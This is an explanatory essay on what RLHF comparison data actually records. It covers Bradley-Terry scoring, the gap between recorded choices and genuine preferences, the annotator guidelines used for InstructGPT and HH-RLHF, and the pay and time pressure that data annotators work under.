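# What human feedback data in RLHF records, compared with human preferences

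## How a choice between two answers becomes training data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgements of the models' answers. A developer shows a person two or more answers to the same prompt and records which one the person picks. The developer uses thousands of these picks to train a second model that scores answers, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Researchers usually call the picks "human preferences".

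Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. A model with only this training tends to continue a text instead of answering it. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with only this first training named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and a list of dated news items. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Developers call this further training post-training, and RLHF is one part of it.

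Researchers first tried RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on text summaries. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. They used a broad mix of requests, mostly from customers trying early versions of InstructGPT. Most descriptions of RLHF still follow the recipe they used.

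### One comparison, step by step

Suppose somebody types that they're panicking about a presentation tomorrow. The developer has already fine-tuned the model on answers written by people (for about 13,000 prompts, in OpenAI's case), so it replies in roughly the right form. The model picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and the developer generates two.

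For example, the two answers could be a pair that Lambert uses to illustrate style. One bluntly tells the person to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other says that the situation sounds stressful, suggests doing one practice run and choosing one or two main points, and gives the person permission to rest. It has 48 words, twice as many as the first.

An annotator, someone who compares or rates model answers for a dataset, reads both answers and clicks on the warmer one. The annotator is usually not the person who is panicking. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and asked them to infer what the person who wrote each prompt wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators' interpretation could differ from what the user meant.

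The click is stored as a row with three entries: the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Sometimes the annotator gives more detail than that. An early interface at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, offered an eight-point scale from strongly favouring one answer to strongly favouring the other, with no midpoint for a tie. Lambert notes that the developers still reduced each rating to a binary signal before training the reward model. The row doesn't show whether the annotator liked the sympathy, the concrete plan or the extra length, or was applying a written rule that answers should be supportive. It also records only that the annotator chose one answer over the other, and both could be wrong.

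Collecting pairs one at a time is slow, so OpenAI showed annotators between four and nine answers and had them rank them all. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36, but pairs from the same ranking are far from independent judgements. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, so the team kept the pairs from each prompt together instead.

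The reward model turns the rows into something a training algorithm can use. Developers often build it from a copy of the language model, with an output layer that produces a single score for a prompt and answer. Training adjusts it until chosen answers tend to score above rejected ones. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts at this stage, none of which had human labels. If the reward model has learned from our comparison, and many like it, to give sympathetic openings high scores, the language model may start producing them in reply to questions no annotator saw.

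To keep this in check, developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

average of [ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(new model ‖ starting model)

Here r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, KL measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets the weight of the KL term. The reward model is only accurate on answers that resemble its training data, and without the KL term, maximizing the score would soon lead the language model to produce answers unlike that data.

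*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, known as DPO, that uses the same rows without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning stage. DPO trains the language model to make the chosen answer more probable and the rejected answer less probable, relative to a fixed copy of the starting model.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Both routes need a rule that connects choices to scores, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It makes the chance of choosing A over B depend only on the difference between their scores:

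P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If annotators choose the warm answer 73% of the time, inverting the formula gives a score difference equal to the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Equal scores correspond to an even split, a difference of 2 to about 88%, and a difference of 3 to about 95%.

In practice, training adjusts the reward model's parameters to minimise the sum of −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the rows, rather than solving for each pair separately. If the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, that row adds 0.31 to the sum; if the chosen answer scores one point lower, the row adds 1.31. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every answer to a given prompt doesn't change the sum, and a score of 4 has no meaning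 by itself.

The formula gives a score difference whatever caused the choices. Statisticians have used Bradley-Terry and its variants since the 1950s to rate players in board games and sports, as Sun, Shen and Ton note in their explainer on reward modelling. If one team in a league always played at home, its rating would reflect home advantage as well as skill. Similarly, annotators who weighed both replies carefully and chose the warm one 73% of the time produce a score difference of about 1, and so do annotators who read neither and picked the longer one 73% of the time. In Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, each item gets one number, called its "strength" or "utility". "Strength" suits a chess player, but "utility" comes from economics and implies much more about what is going on in a person's mind.

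The Bradley-Terry model restricts the pattern of choices. If annotators choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C equally often, they should choose A over C about 88% of the time. But data that break this pattern still produce scores. If annotators choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 73% of the time, the best fit gives all three answers the same score, just as it would if annotators were undecided between them.

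The size of the fitted difference also doesn't measure how strongly annotators prefer one answer. If every annotator finds the warm answer slightly better and always chooses it, the fitted difference grows without limit. If half of them love it and half hate it, their choices split evenly and the difference is zero.

### What "preference" means

In decision theory, the formal study of choice, a preference is part of an agent's ranking of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* starts with two conditions on this ranking. Completeness requires that for any two options, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other. An agent who ranks each at least as high as the other is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that an agent who ranks C at least as high as B, and B at least as high as A, also ranks C at least as high as A. According to the entry, philosophers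 dispute even this modest starting point.

In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if an agent's ranking of gambles meets two more conditions, continuity and independence, a single numerical function represents the whole ranking, and rational choice amounts to maximising its expected value. In *Lecture 8* of his course on post-training, Lambert says RLHF relies on this result to justify a single score. He thinks essentially none of the conditions hold for annotators, because their preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on framing, and can be circular when the material is complex.

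A developer can fit Bradley-Terry without believing that these conditions hold, as a sports statistician does, and use the scores only to predict clicks. The conditions matter once somebody interprets the scores as what people want. The notation encourages that interpretation. Rafailov and colleagues write a recorded choice with ≻, the sign that decision theorists use for "strictly prefers", and assume that some hidden reward function generated it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) connects this practice with the economists' tradition of revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they do, and criticizes AI researchers for often taking the underlying theory for granted.

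People use "prefer" more loosely in everyday speech. A person can prefer tea to coffee for forty years, or prefer one paint sample to another only while comparing them in a shop. The tea drinker has a stable preference, a ranking that existed before anyone asked and stays the same when the question is repeated later or put in equivalent words. The paint customer may have a constructed preference, a judgement formed on the spot from whatever the question and the options make salient. Survey researchers also recognise non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no opinion on the matter. A row of training data looks the same in all three cases.

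Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, list what the standard pipeline has to assume about its annotators:

- Each person has a preference about the answers.
- The annotation task validly captures that preference.
- When annotators disagree, pooling their choices recovers the true signal.

The panicking speaker shows how each could fail. An annotator with no view on how to console strangers still has to pick an answer. Two annotators may have clear views but answer different questions, because one reads "helpful" as "informative" and the other reads it as "emotionally supportive". If 60 of 100 annotators want comfort and 40 want brevity, pooling their choices produces a score difference of 0.4 in favour of comfort, the same as if all 100 leaned slightly that way.

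Other researchers had already disputed the assumption about pooling, arguing that disagreement can reflect real differences in values. Ghafouri and colleagues focus on whether the preference exists and whether the task captures it, and they support their doubts with tests on two existing datasets. They treat the assumptions as matters of degree, which seems right. A choice is decent evidence of a preference when annotators understand the criterion in the same way, hold lasting views, and use an interface that does not distort those views. They accept that many RLHF tasks plausibly meet these conditions, especially those where one answer is clearly better. They are worried about value-laden or ambiguous material, such as political neutrality or emotional support.

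### Two kinds of consistency

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes two common ways to check the quality of annotators' choices. Designers can label some items themselves and see whether annotators give the same labels, which measures conformity with the designers. They can also compute inter-annotator agreement, which is how often different annotators make the same choice on the same item. Ouyang and colleagues report agreement of 72.6% among the annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data and 77.3% in a separate group who produced none of it, and they call these rates quite high. Annotators making a simple choice between two answers at random would agree 50% of the time.

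Test-retest consistency measures how often one annotator makes the same choice when shown the same item again. It can differ between two groups that have the same rate of agreement between annotators. Suppose the members of one group have firm tastes, and 84% always choose the warm answer in a pair while 16% always choose the blunt one. Two members drawn at random then make the same choice with probability 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73%. In a second group, no one has firm tastes, and every member chooses the warm answer with probability 0.84 on each occasion. Agreement between annotators is again 73%, and Bradley-Terry assigns both groups the same score difference, about 1.7. Only asking the same annotators again distinguishes the groups, because test-retest consistency is 100% in the first and 73% in the second.

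So reasonable agreement among annotators cannot show that any of them holds a stable preference. Having the same person rate the same output twice would help, but Ghafouri and colleagues point out that this rarely happens in widely used RLHF datasets. Even repeat ratings would miss some problems, because an annotator who always picks the longer answer, or always reads "helpful" as "informative", will pass every retest.

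### Where developers still use human comparisons

Human comparisons make up a smaller share of post-training than they did in 2022. For mathematics and code, developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program, rather than an annotator, checks whether the answer is correct or the tests pass. Where no such check exists, another language model can often compare the answers. In *Lecture 7* of the same course, Lambert says that this AI feedback eventually became the default. He estimates that a human preference label costs $1 to $10 or more per prompt, while a model's costs less than a cent.

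According to Lambert, the leading laboratories still treat human data as a competitive advantage, and recent research favours sending the hard cases to people and most of the rest to models. Developers have not made public how they split the work for their latest models. Ghafouri and colleagues name safety training, personalisation and evaluation as areas where preference-based supervision remains central. Evaluation based on human preferences has also become a business. Lambert reports that Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from anonymous models, reached annualised revenue of roughly $100 million in 2026, about eight months after it began selling comparison tests to companies. Developers who let a model do the judging also still need human judgements to check it against.

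Lambert repeats, with some sympathy, a rule of thumb from the early arguments over AI feedback that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback has little noise but more bias. On this view, human annotators' errors are scattered around the right answer, so collecting more comparisons averages them out. But if annotators tend to favor the same answers for a reason unrelated to quality, such as the answers' length, collecting more comparisons won't remove that bias.

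## What annotators are told to prefer

Annotators may share a preference because the developer told them what to prefer. Before anyone compares answers, the developer usually writes labelling guidelines that define a better answer, and keeps only the applicants who follow them well enough. Teams at OpenAI and Anthropic described both steps in detail between 2019 and 2022. Practice may well have changed since, but these researchers were unusually frank about whose judgement they wanted.

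### Teaching annotators the researchers' standard

For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI researchers sent Scale AI written instructions and about 100 example comparisons, and Scale's annotators picked the best of four texts. The annotators and researchers made the same pick 46% of the time on summaries of Reddit posts and 38% of the time on a task about the sentiment of a text, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers warned against having the same annotators whose labels trained a model also evaluate it, because the model could do well by exploiting quirks of the labelling process.

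In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) wanted a model to write summaries of fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". They hired annotators because they didn't have time to make all the comparisons themselves.

The researchers began by comparing summaries, hired a few annotators, talked through the disagreements, and then drafted instructions for a larger group. New annotators went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some of these, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the annotators who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. After that, 10% to 20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool so that the researchers could keep measuring agreement. The researchers also ran a chat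 room, held office hours and occasional video calls about disagreements, and fired the lowest performers.

The written instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. They gave no firm rule for trading one quality off against another. The team told annotators they would pick that up "through practice and feedback on our website", so annotators learned part of the standard from the researchers' corrections instead of the written instructions.

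On one subset of the comparisons, annotators agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other (77% and 73% of the time, with overlapping margins of error). When the researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Much of the disagreement among people who shared a standard was therefore not a settled difference in taste. One of them may have missed something in the post, or may have persuaded the other.

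The team also tried leaving out the annotators who agreed with them least, which didn't make the reward model more accurate. But these annotators had already passed the training stage.

### How OpenAI chose InstructGPT's annotators

Ouyang and colleagues applied this approach to the much wider range of requests used for InstructGPT. Applicants flagged sensitive text, ranked several answers to the same prompt, and wrote their own answers to delicate prompts. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and graded the written answers out of seven. They also asked applicants which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for, because they wanted a team that could cover many groups but couldn't legally hire by demographic.

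The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement with their own judgments on flagging and ranking, and 6 out of 7 for the writing. The final selection was subjective. During the project, the researchers answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room and rewrote instructions that were confusing or inconsistent.

The screening doesn't seem to have made the annotators agree with each other more. They agreed 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the separate group, which had taken no screening test. The reason is unclear, but OpenAI was selecting for agreement with its researchers and the ability to spot sensitive content, and people who notice subtle problems may find more to disagree about.

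Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model had merely learned the habits of particular annotators. They split the annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of annotators in the training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of annotators in the held-out group 69.6% of the time. This is good evidence that the choices had a common pattern. But all five groups were working for OpenAI on the same project, so the test can't show whether that pattern came from shared preferences or shared instructions.

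"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes its procedure as "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and by extension to OpenAI's, because the researchers wrote the instructions and answered the annotators' questions. The paper also lists other influences: the annotators' own views, the customers who supplied the prompts, and the fact that annotators were doing a paid job.

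OpenAI asked annotators to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". All 19 annotators who answered a voluntary survey agreed that the instructions were clear, 11 of them strongly. Coyne is less confident that annotators understood what OpenAI wanted. He points out that an annotator could take the instruction as a request to apply company policy, her own sense of the words or the standards of her community. The survey doesn't rule this out, since two people can each find an instruction clear and understand it differently.

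### A rule that overrides taste

OpenAI told the annotators producing InstructGPT's training data to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Ouyang and colleagues explain that these two criteria were what they really cared about, but that training for them would have required difficult decisions about when the model should refuse a request, which they left for later.

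The evaluation guidelines included a rule for conflicts. Annotators had to rank the more truthful and harmless answer above the more helpful one, unless three conditions all held:

- One answer was much more helpful than the other.
- That answer was only slightly less truthful or harmless.
- The task was not in a high-stakes domain, such as therapy, loan applications, or medical or legal advice.

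Suppose a parent asks how to look after a child with a fever. Answer A is a clear plan with one small mistake about how often to take the child's temperature. Answer B has no mistakes but is too general to be much use. An annotator with children would much rather have A. It meets two of the conditions because it is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful. But the exception doesn't apply to medical advice, so she has to choose B. If the question had been about baking bread, with an equally small mistake in A, she would have chosen A.

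If she had seen the fever question earlier in the project, while producing training data, she would have chosen A, because the instructions then put helpfulness first. Her taste and the two answers are the same on both occasions, but the rows record opposite choices. If every annotator followed the instructions, the Bradley-Terry score difference between A and B would change sign.

Annotators could use their own preferences in borderline cases that the other rules didn't settle. OpenAI told them to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them, so they had to consider what they would want as customers.

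InstructGPT's best-known result is that annotators preferred the largest model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time. The switch makes this result somewhat more impressive, because OpenAI trained the model on choices that put helpfulness first and tested it on choices that put truthfulness and harmlessness first. But the two standards favour different answers only when a more helpful answer is also less truthful or more harmful, and on many everyday requests they would favour the same one.

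Stiennon and colleagues told their annotators more plainly to discount what they liked. Annotators scoring summaries of news articles had to put less emphasis on how smoothly the sentences ran, because the human-written summaries in that dataset had started out as bullet points and the team didn't want them marked down for it.

Rules like these can have unintended effects. Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. Its answer was that there was no way to predict this accurately, followed by a list of factors such as the size of the cannonball and its distance from the pumpkin. The researchers thought the pumpkin would most likely explode. They suspect that the model hedges partly because their guidelines instructed annotators to reward "epistemic humility", or admitting the limits of one's knowledge. Annotators may then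 have rewarded hedging in general, and the reward model may have learned to score it highly. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but it is plausible.

Nobody can check this from the comparisons alone, because a row doesn't show which rule the annotator was applying. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) finds the same gap in data annotation generally. Annotators normally don't keep track of the guidelines they rely on, so the link between a rule and a label is lost. The paper proposes recording the relevant guidelines with each label. If OpenAI had done this, it could have counted the hedging answers that won because of the rule on humility.

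### Leaving "helpful" and "harmless" open

Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the dataset now known as HH-RLHF. The researchers mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, because they wanted to test a training method rather than define those words.

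For "Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback", Anthropic recruited annotators in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and others through Upwork. About 20 of the Mechanical Turk workers produced about 80% of the data. The researchers kept working with those whose conversations with the model were sophisticated and varied, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge answers well. They banned a few people for very poor work but didn't filter anyone by agreement with the researchers.

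The annotators also wrote the messages that the model was answering. They asked for help with a task of their choosing, saw two replies, picked one and continued the conversation from there. Unlike annotators in OpenAI's design, they did not have to guess what a stranger had meant, although they may have asked for help only because it was their job.

When Anthropic's researchers labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the annotators about 63% of the time. Bai and colleagues call this poor next to OpenAI's figures. A statistic called kappa makes it easier to compare with the 2019 experiment, in which annotators had four options instead of two:

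κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If guesses would fall evenly across the options, Anthropic's 63% agreement on two options gives a kappa of 0.26. The 46% agreement on four options in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* gives 0.28, and the 77% that Stiennon and colleagues reached gives 0.54. On this rough measure, Anthropic's annotators agreed with its researchers about as much as Scale's annotators had agreed with OpenAI's researchers before OpenAI started training annotators to agree.

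The looser instructions probably explain only part of the difference. Open-ended conversations may be harder to judge than short summaries of a post that both parties can read. Bai and colleagues also suspect that the 320 comparisons were unrepresentative, because their reward model was several percentage points less accurate on them than on the rest of the test data.

Anthropic told annotators that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only answers that were both honest and helpful. It didn't expect them to check many facts, and they often chose answers containing broken web links.

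In the harmlessness part of the project, annotators tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and then picked the more harmful of two replies. An annotator who picks the better plan for a bank robbery is marking it as more harmful, so a developer training a harmless assistant has to count that reply as the loser. Nobody could tell from the click alone that the annotator was choosing the more harmful reply. Combining helpfulness and harmlessness data also takes care, because a refusal is often the safest answer and the least useful one. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly for one of the two qualities did much worse than chance at judging the other.

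### Error or finding?

Whether 63% agreement is a failure depends on what Anthropic was trying to collect. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, the dataset's builders write one view into the guidelines, and annotators apply it whether or not they share it. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own view. A social media company automating enforcement of its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues think that neither is better in general, and that anyone building a dataset should choose one and say which.

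The same choices can mean different things depending on whether annotators are following guidelines or giving their own views. Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators choose the warm answer for the person panicking about tomorrow's presentation, and 40 choose the blunt one. If the guidelines rank supportive answers higher, the 40 blunt choices are errors. Either those annotators misapplied the rule or the rule was unclear, and the developer should retrain them or rewrite the rule. If the developer had asked for the annotators' own views, the 40 choices would show that many people prefer the blunt answer, and retraining those annotators would distort the data.

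Whether screening makes sense also depends on what annotators are there to do. If they are there to apply OpenAI's rules, it makes sense to prefer applicants who agree with OpenAI's researchers at least 75% of the time. In a survey of people's own views, the same screening would bias the sample toward people who agree with the researchers. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that descriptive annotation has no correct answers to check against, which makes it hard to tell a real difference of opinion from a careless click.

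In an experiment on how much guidelines matter, 60 annotators, randomly divided into three groups of 20, all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| What annotators received | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
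| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The 73.9% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because people often agree by accident when one label is much more common than the other. Given the two numbers in the top row, chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement. InstructGPT's annotators agreed slightly less often, at 72.6%, but they were comparing two answers that were each about equally likely to win. Chance agreement in that case is about 50%, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.45.

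The annotators with detailed guidelines agreed far more than the others, so guidelines can get people to apply a view they may not hold. The result for the short definition is more relevant to RLHF. Annotators given that definition were supposed to apply it, yet they agreed no more than the people giving personal opinions, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues conclude that people with little guidance tend to fall back on their own views. The sample was only 200 posts, and labelling hate speech is different from comparing chatbot answers, but a developer who gives annotators the word "harmless" and a sentence of explanation shouldn't assume that they are all applying the developer's meaning.

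Stiennon and colleagues' dataset is clearly prescriptive. InstructGPT's is mostly prescriptive, but annotators were told to use "your best judgment" where the rules didn't cover a case. HH-RLHF is harder to classify. Anthropic asked annotators to use their own understanding of "helpful", as a descriptive project would, but then reduced their answers to a single set of binary choices for training one assistant. Röttger and colleagues warn about such intermediate data, which neither represent a range of views in an interpretable form nor reflect one view consistently. However, Bai and colleagues were mainly testing a training method, and their results suggest that even loosely specified choices were good enough for that.

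A company can also mix the two aims in one page of instructions. Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, an undated template from a company that supplies annotators to AI developers, opens by saying that the client wants to know which responses "people prefer" and why. It then tells annotators to rank the answers by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order. An annotator who cares more about accuracy than helpfulness has to ignore that preference when ranking, even though the stated purpose is to learn what people prefer. The template also requires annotators to explain each ranking in writing, including any trade-offs, which would preserve some of what the ranking alone leaves out. It's a vendor's sample, so it isn't evidence of what any particular developer has used.

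### Does it matter if guidelines override taste?

A developer could reply that guidelines exist to override annotators' tastes. Exam boards give markers a mark scheme so that a student's grade won't depend on whether the marker enjoys the essay, and people don't consider it a flaw that the grades leave out the markers' tastes. An assistant that gives medical advice should be accurate even if annotators prefer a confident mistake. Anthropic's experience with the broken links supports this, since annotators with a lot of freedom often rewarded answers that only looked well sourced.

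Written guidelines also have a political advantage over the unstated tastes of about 20 prolific Mechanical Turk workers. As Röttger and colleagues point out, other people can read the guidelines and challenge them.

This reply is mostly right, but it depends on the guidelines being public and capturing what they are meant to capture. High agreement among annotators doesn't guarantee the second condition. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) retells a story about UCLA researchers who sorted television programmes into categories of violence. The researchers concentrated on getting annotators to agree, and succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

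For such subjective concepts, Kraus and Kroll advise relying on annotators' ordinary understanding rather than defining everything exhaustively. That seems sensible for judging whether a reply would comfort a nervous speaker, but it would be a poor way to judge whether a reply gives the right dose of a drug. A single comparison can involve both kinds of judgement, and the annotator must still make one choice.

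The developer who gives this reply must also give up the claim that the choices are simply "human preferences". When the annotator chooses the vague but accurate answer about the fever, she reports that it does better under OpenAI's evaluation guidelines as she understands them. She may like the other answer more, just as a marker may give a higher grade to an essay she enjoyed less. A Bradley-Terry score fitted to such choices estimates how well an answer meets those guidelines in the judgment of the people OpenAI selected and trained. That can be an excellent training target, and often a better one than taste. But if the developer then announces that "humans prefer" the resulting model, it makes the company's decision about what counts as a better answer sound like the result of a poll.

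Some of the annotators' own preferences surely remain in the data, because no set of guidelines covers every case. It is hard to tell how much remains for InstructGPT, because OpenAI collected only one annotator's choice for most comparisons and so has little record of where annotators differed. Developers could find out by giving the same pairs of answers to similar groups of annotators, with and without the guidelines, much as Röttger and colleagues did with Twitter posts. Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how different instructions affect annotators' choices and, through them, the model.

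## Pay, time limits and working conditions

Annotators are paid to apply guidelines on what counts as a better answer, often under time limits. Surveys, interviews and journalism give good evidence that many people who produce data for AI are poorly paid and work under pressure. There is also some evidence that people's labels for single items, such as whether a post is offensive, shift as they work. There is no direct evidence that bad working conditions change which of two answers an annotator chooses.

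### Pay

The best-known case of low pay comes from Kenya. TIME magazine reported in January 2023 that workers there had earned $2 an hour for making ChatGPT less toxic, according to a Bloomberg article quoted by FlowingData. The workers labelled harmful text rather than comparing a chatbot's answers, so the case isn't evidence about RLHF comparisons.

More recent figures from Kenya have a similar limit. For *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) surveyed 134 data workers there in December 2025. Nearly half worked between 40 and 60 hours a week. The most common salary was $200 to $300 a month, compared with a national average of $540, and only one person earned more than $500. At those hours and that salary, a worker would earn between about $0.77 and $1.73 an hour. Sixty of the workers saw graphic content every day, and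 those who saw more of it didn't consistently earn more.

The researchers reached these workers through a messaging channel run by a local data workers' collective, which may attract people who are unhappy with their jobs. Only 33 of the 134 said they verified user preferences, for example in chatbots, while 120 labelled data and 67 moderated content. Many did several kinds of work. The figures for pay and hours cover all 134 workers, so they can't show what the 33 earned.

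Pay is higher in the United States, but many workers there still struggle. The union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The workers reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and about a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for time when no tasks were available. A worker with the median wage and hours who also waits eight unpaid hours a week earns about $11.76 for each hour at the computer.

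Both organisations campaign on these issues, and 160 people are a small part of the workforce. The Nation (2025) reported an estimate that Google alone may rely on as many as 12,000 such workers at seven to ten contractors. But the survey's median is close to the pay journalists found among people who judged chatbot answers. In 2023 Bloomberg interviewed workers at two contractors, Appen and Accenture, who reviewed answers from Google's chatbot Bard. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* reported that some earned as little as $14 an hour.

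### Targets and deadlines

Low pay by itself needn't make anyone careless. Rules that reward speed are a more likely cause of hurried work.

In *Whose AI Dream?*, Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) describe how such rules worked at annotation companies in India. They interviewed 25 annotators, ten people who managed annotation and twelve practitioners who used the data. Most of the annotators labelled images and video for the car industry, for example by drawing boxes around pedestrians.

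The companies set daily targets. One method was to give a sample of the work to the best, average and worst performers and take the mean of what they completed. Once most of the team could reach the target, the company commonly raised it. One annotator's target went from 30 images a day to 40, then 50, then 65. Correcting work that had failed the previous day's checks didn't count towards the target. The annotators usually worked 8 to 10 hours a day and sometimes 12, and none received extra pay for extra hours.

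Annotators responded by preferring quick tasks. Drawing a box around a car takes much less time than marking every pixel of a street scene, but both tasks had the same target number of images. Wang and colleagues attribute this preference to unrealistic targets, not laziness.

The companies also checked the work heavily. An analyst examined each file, with one analyst for every four or five annotators. A senior analyst then checked a sample, and a project manager looked at the data before delivery. By then accuracy was usually about 98%. Targets could do more damage to comparisons than to image labels, because an analyst can see that a box misses the pedestrian, but a hurried choice between two chatbot answers is much harder to spot in the recorded data. Wang and colleagues didn't study comparisons, though.

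People who judge chatbot answers describe similar pressure. Documents that Bloomberg saw in 2023 show that some workers had as little as three minutes to audit an answer, according to the passage quoted in OSnews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they're overworked*. Workers without specific expertise had to assess answers about medication doses and state laws.

bianet's *Humans in the machine*, published in October 2026, includes a more recent complaint from a communications specialist, under the name Victoria, who worked through a talent broker on a contract for a leading AI laboratory. She says the client drastically cut the time for each task, and workers weren't paid for tasks that ran over. Meanwhile, the project's workforce tripled. Under those terms, an annotator who takes another minute to check a claim risks losing all pay for the task.

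SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* is by a writer who did this kind of work for several companies and found the time too short for a considered result. Many of the AI workers The Guardian interviewed also found it too short. In the American survey, more than half of those who received an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. And 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

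A payment scheme can also reward speed without a deadline. In an appendix to their paper on HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues remark that the pay structure of some workers rewarded quicker conversations. This matters more for RLHF than most of the reporting, because these workers helped make a widely used comparison dataset. They gained by settling on an answer sooner, but the remark doesn't establish that anyone chose a different answer because of this incentive.

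Some work rules change what annotators can judge, even when they have plenty of time. Google's contractor GlobalLogic once let annotators skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, such as in coding or mathematics. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, drawing on a December 2024 report by TechCrunch, says a new rule required annotators to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the field.

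An annotator with no medical training might have to rate an answer about a drug dose. She can't tell whether the dose is right, but she can see that the answer has clear headings and short paragraphs, and under the new rule she should rate those. Google replied that annotators provide valuable feedback on style and format as well as content, and that the ratings help it measure its systems in aggregate but don't directly affect its algorithms. That makes the rule more defensible, since Google was asking for partial judgments on purpose. But a developer who pools these ratings without the notes can't tell whether a given rating reflects an expert's opinion of the dose or a novice's opinion of the headings.

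Annotators who dislike such rules may have little power to change them. Sakshi Post's *Google lays off over 200 AI contractors* relays a WIRED report that more than 200 contractors on projects including Gemini lost their jobs in August 2025, some with little or no warning. The report raised concerns about retaliation against attempts to unionize. Google said GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were responsible for working conditions.

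Older datasets were not necessarily collected under these conditions. InstructGPT's contractors could ask OpenAI's researchers questions in a shared chat room, which sounds very different from Victoria's project.

### From conditions to labels

Workers' reports that they have too little time are evidence about their working conditions, but researchers have to compare the labels to show an effect on the data.

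*Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) found that annotators became slightly less likely to label material as hateful or offensive as a session went on. Tiredness could explain this, but annotators may also get used to offensive material, or change their idea of what is offensive after seeing more examples. The finding is about an item's position in the session, so it can't show how lower pay or a shorter deadline would affect labels.

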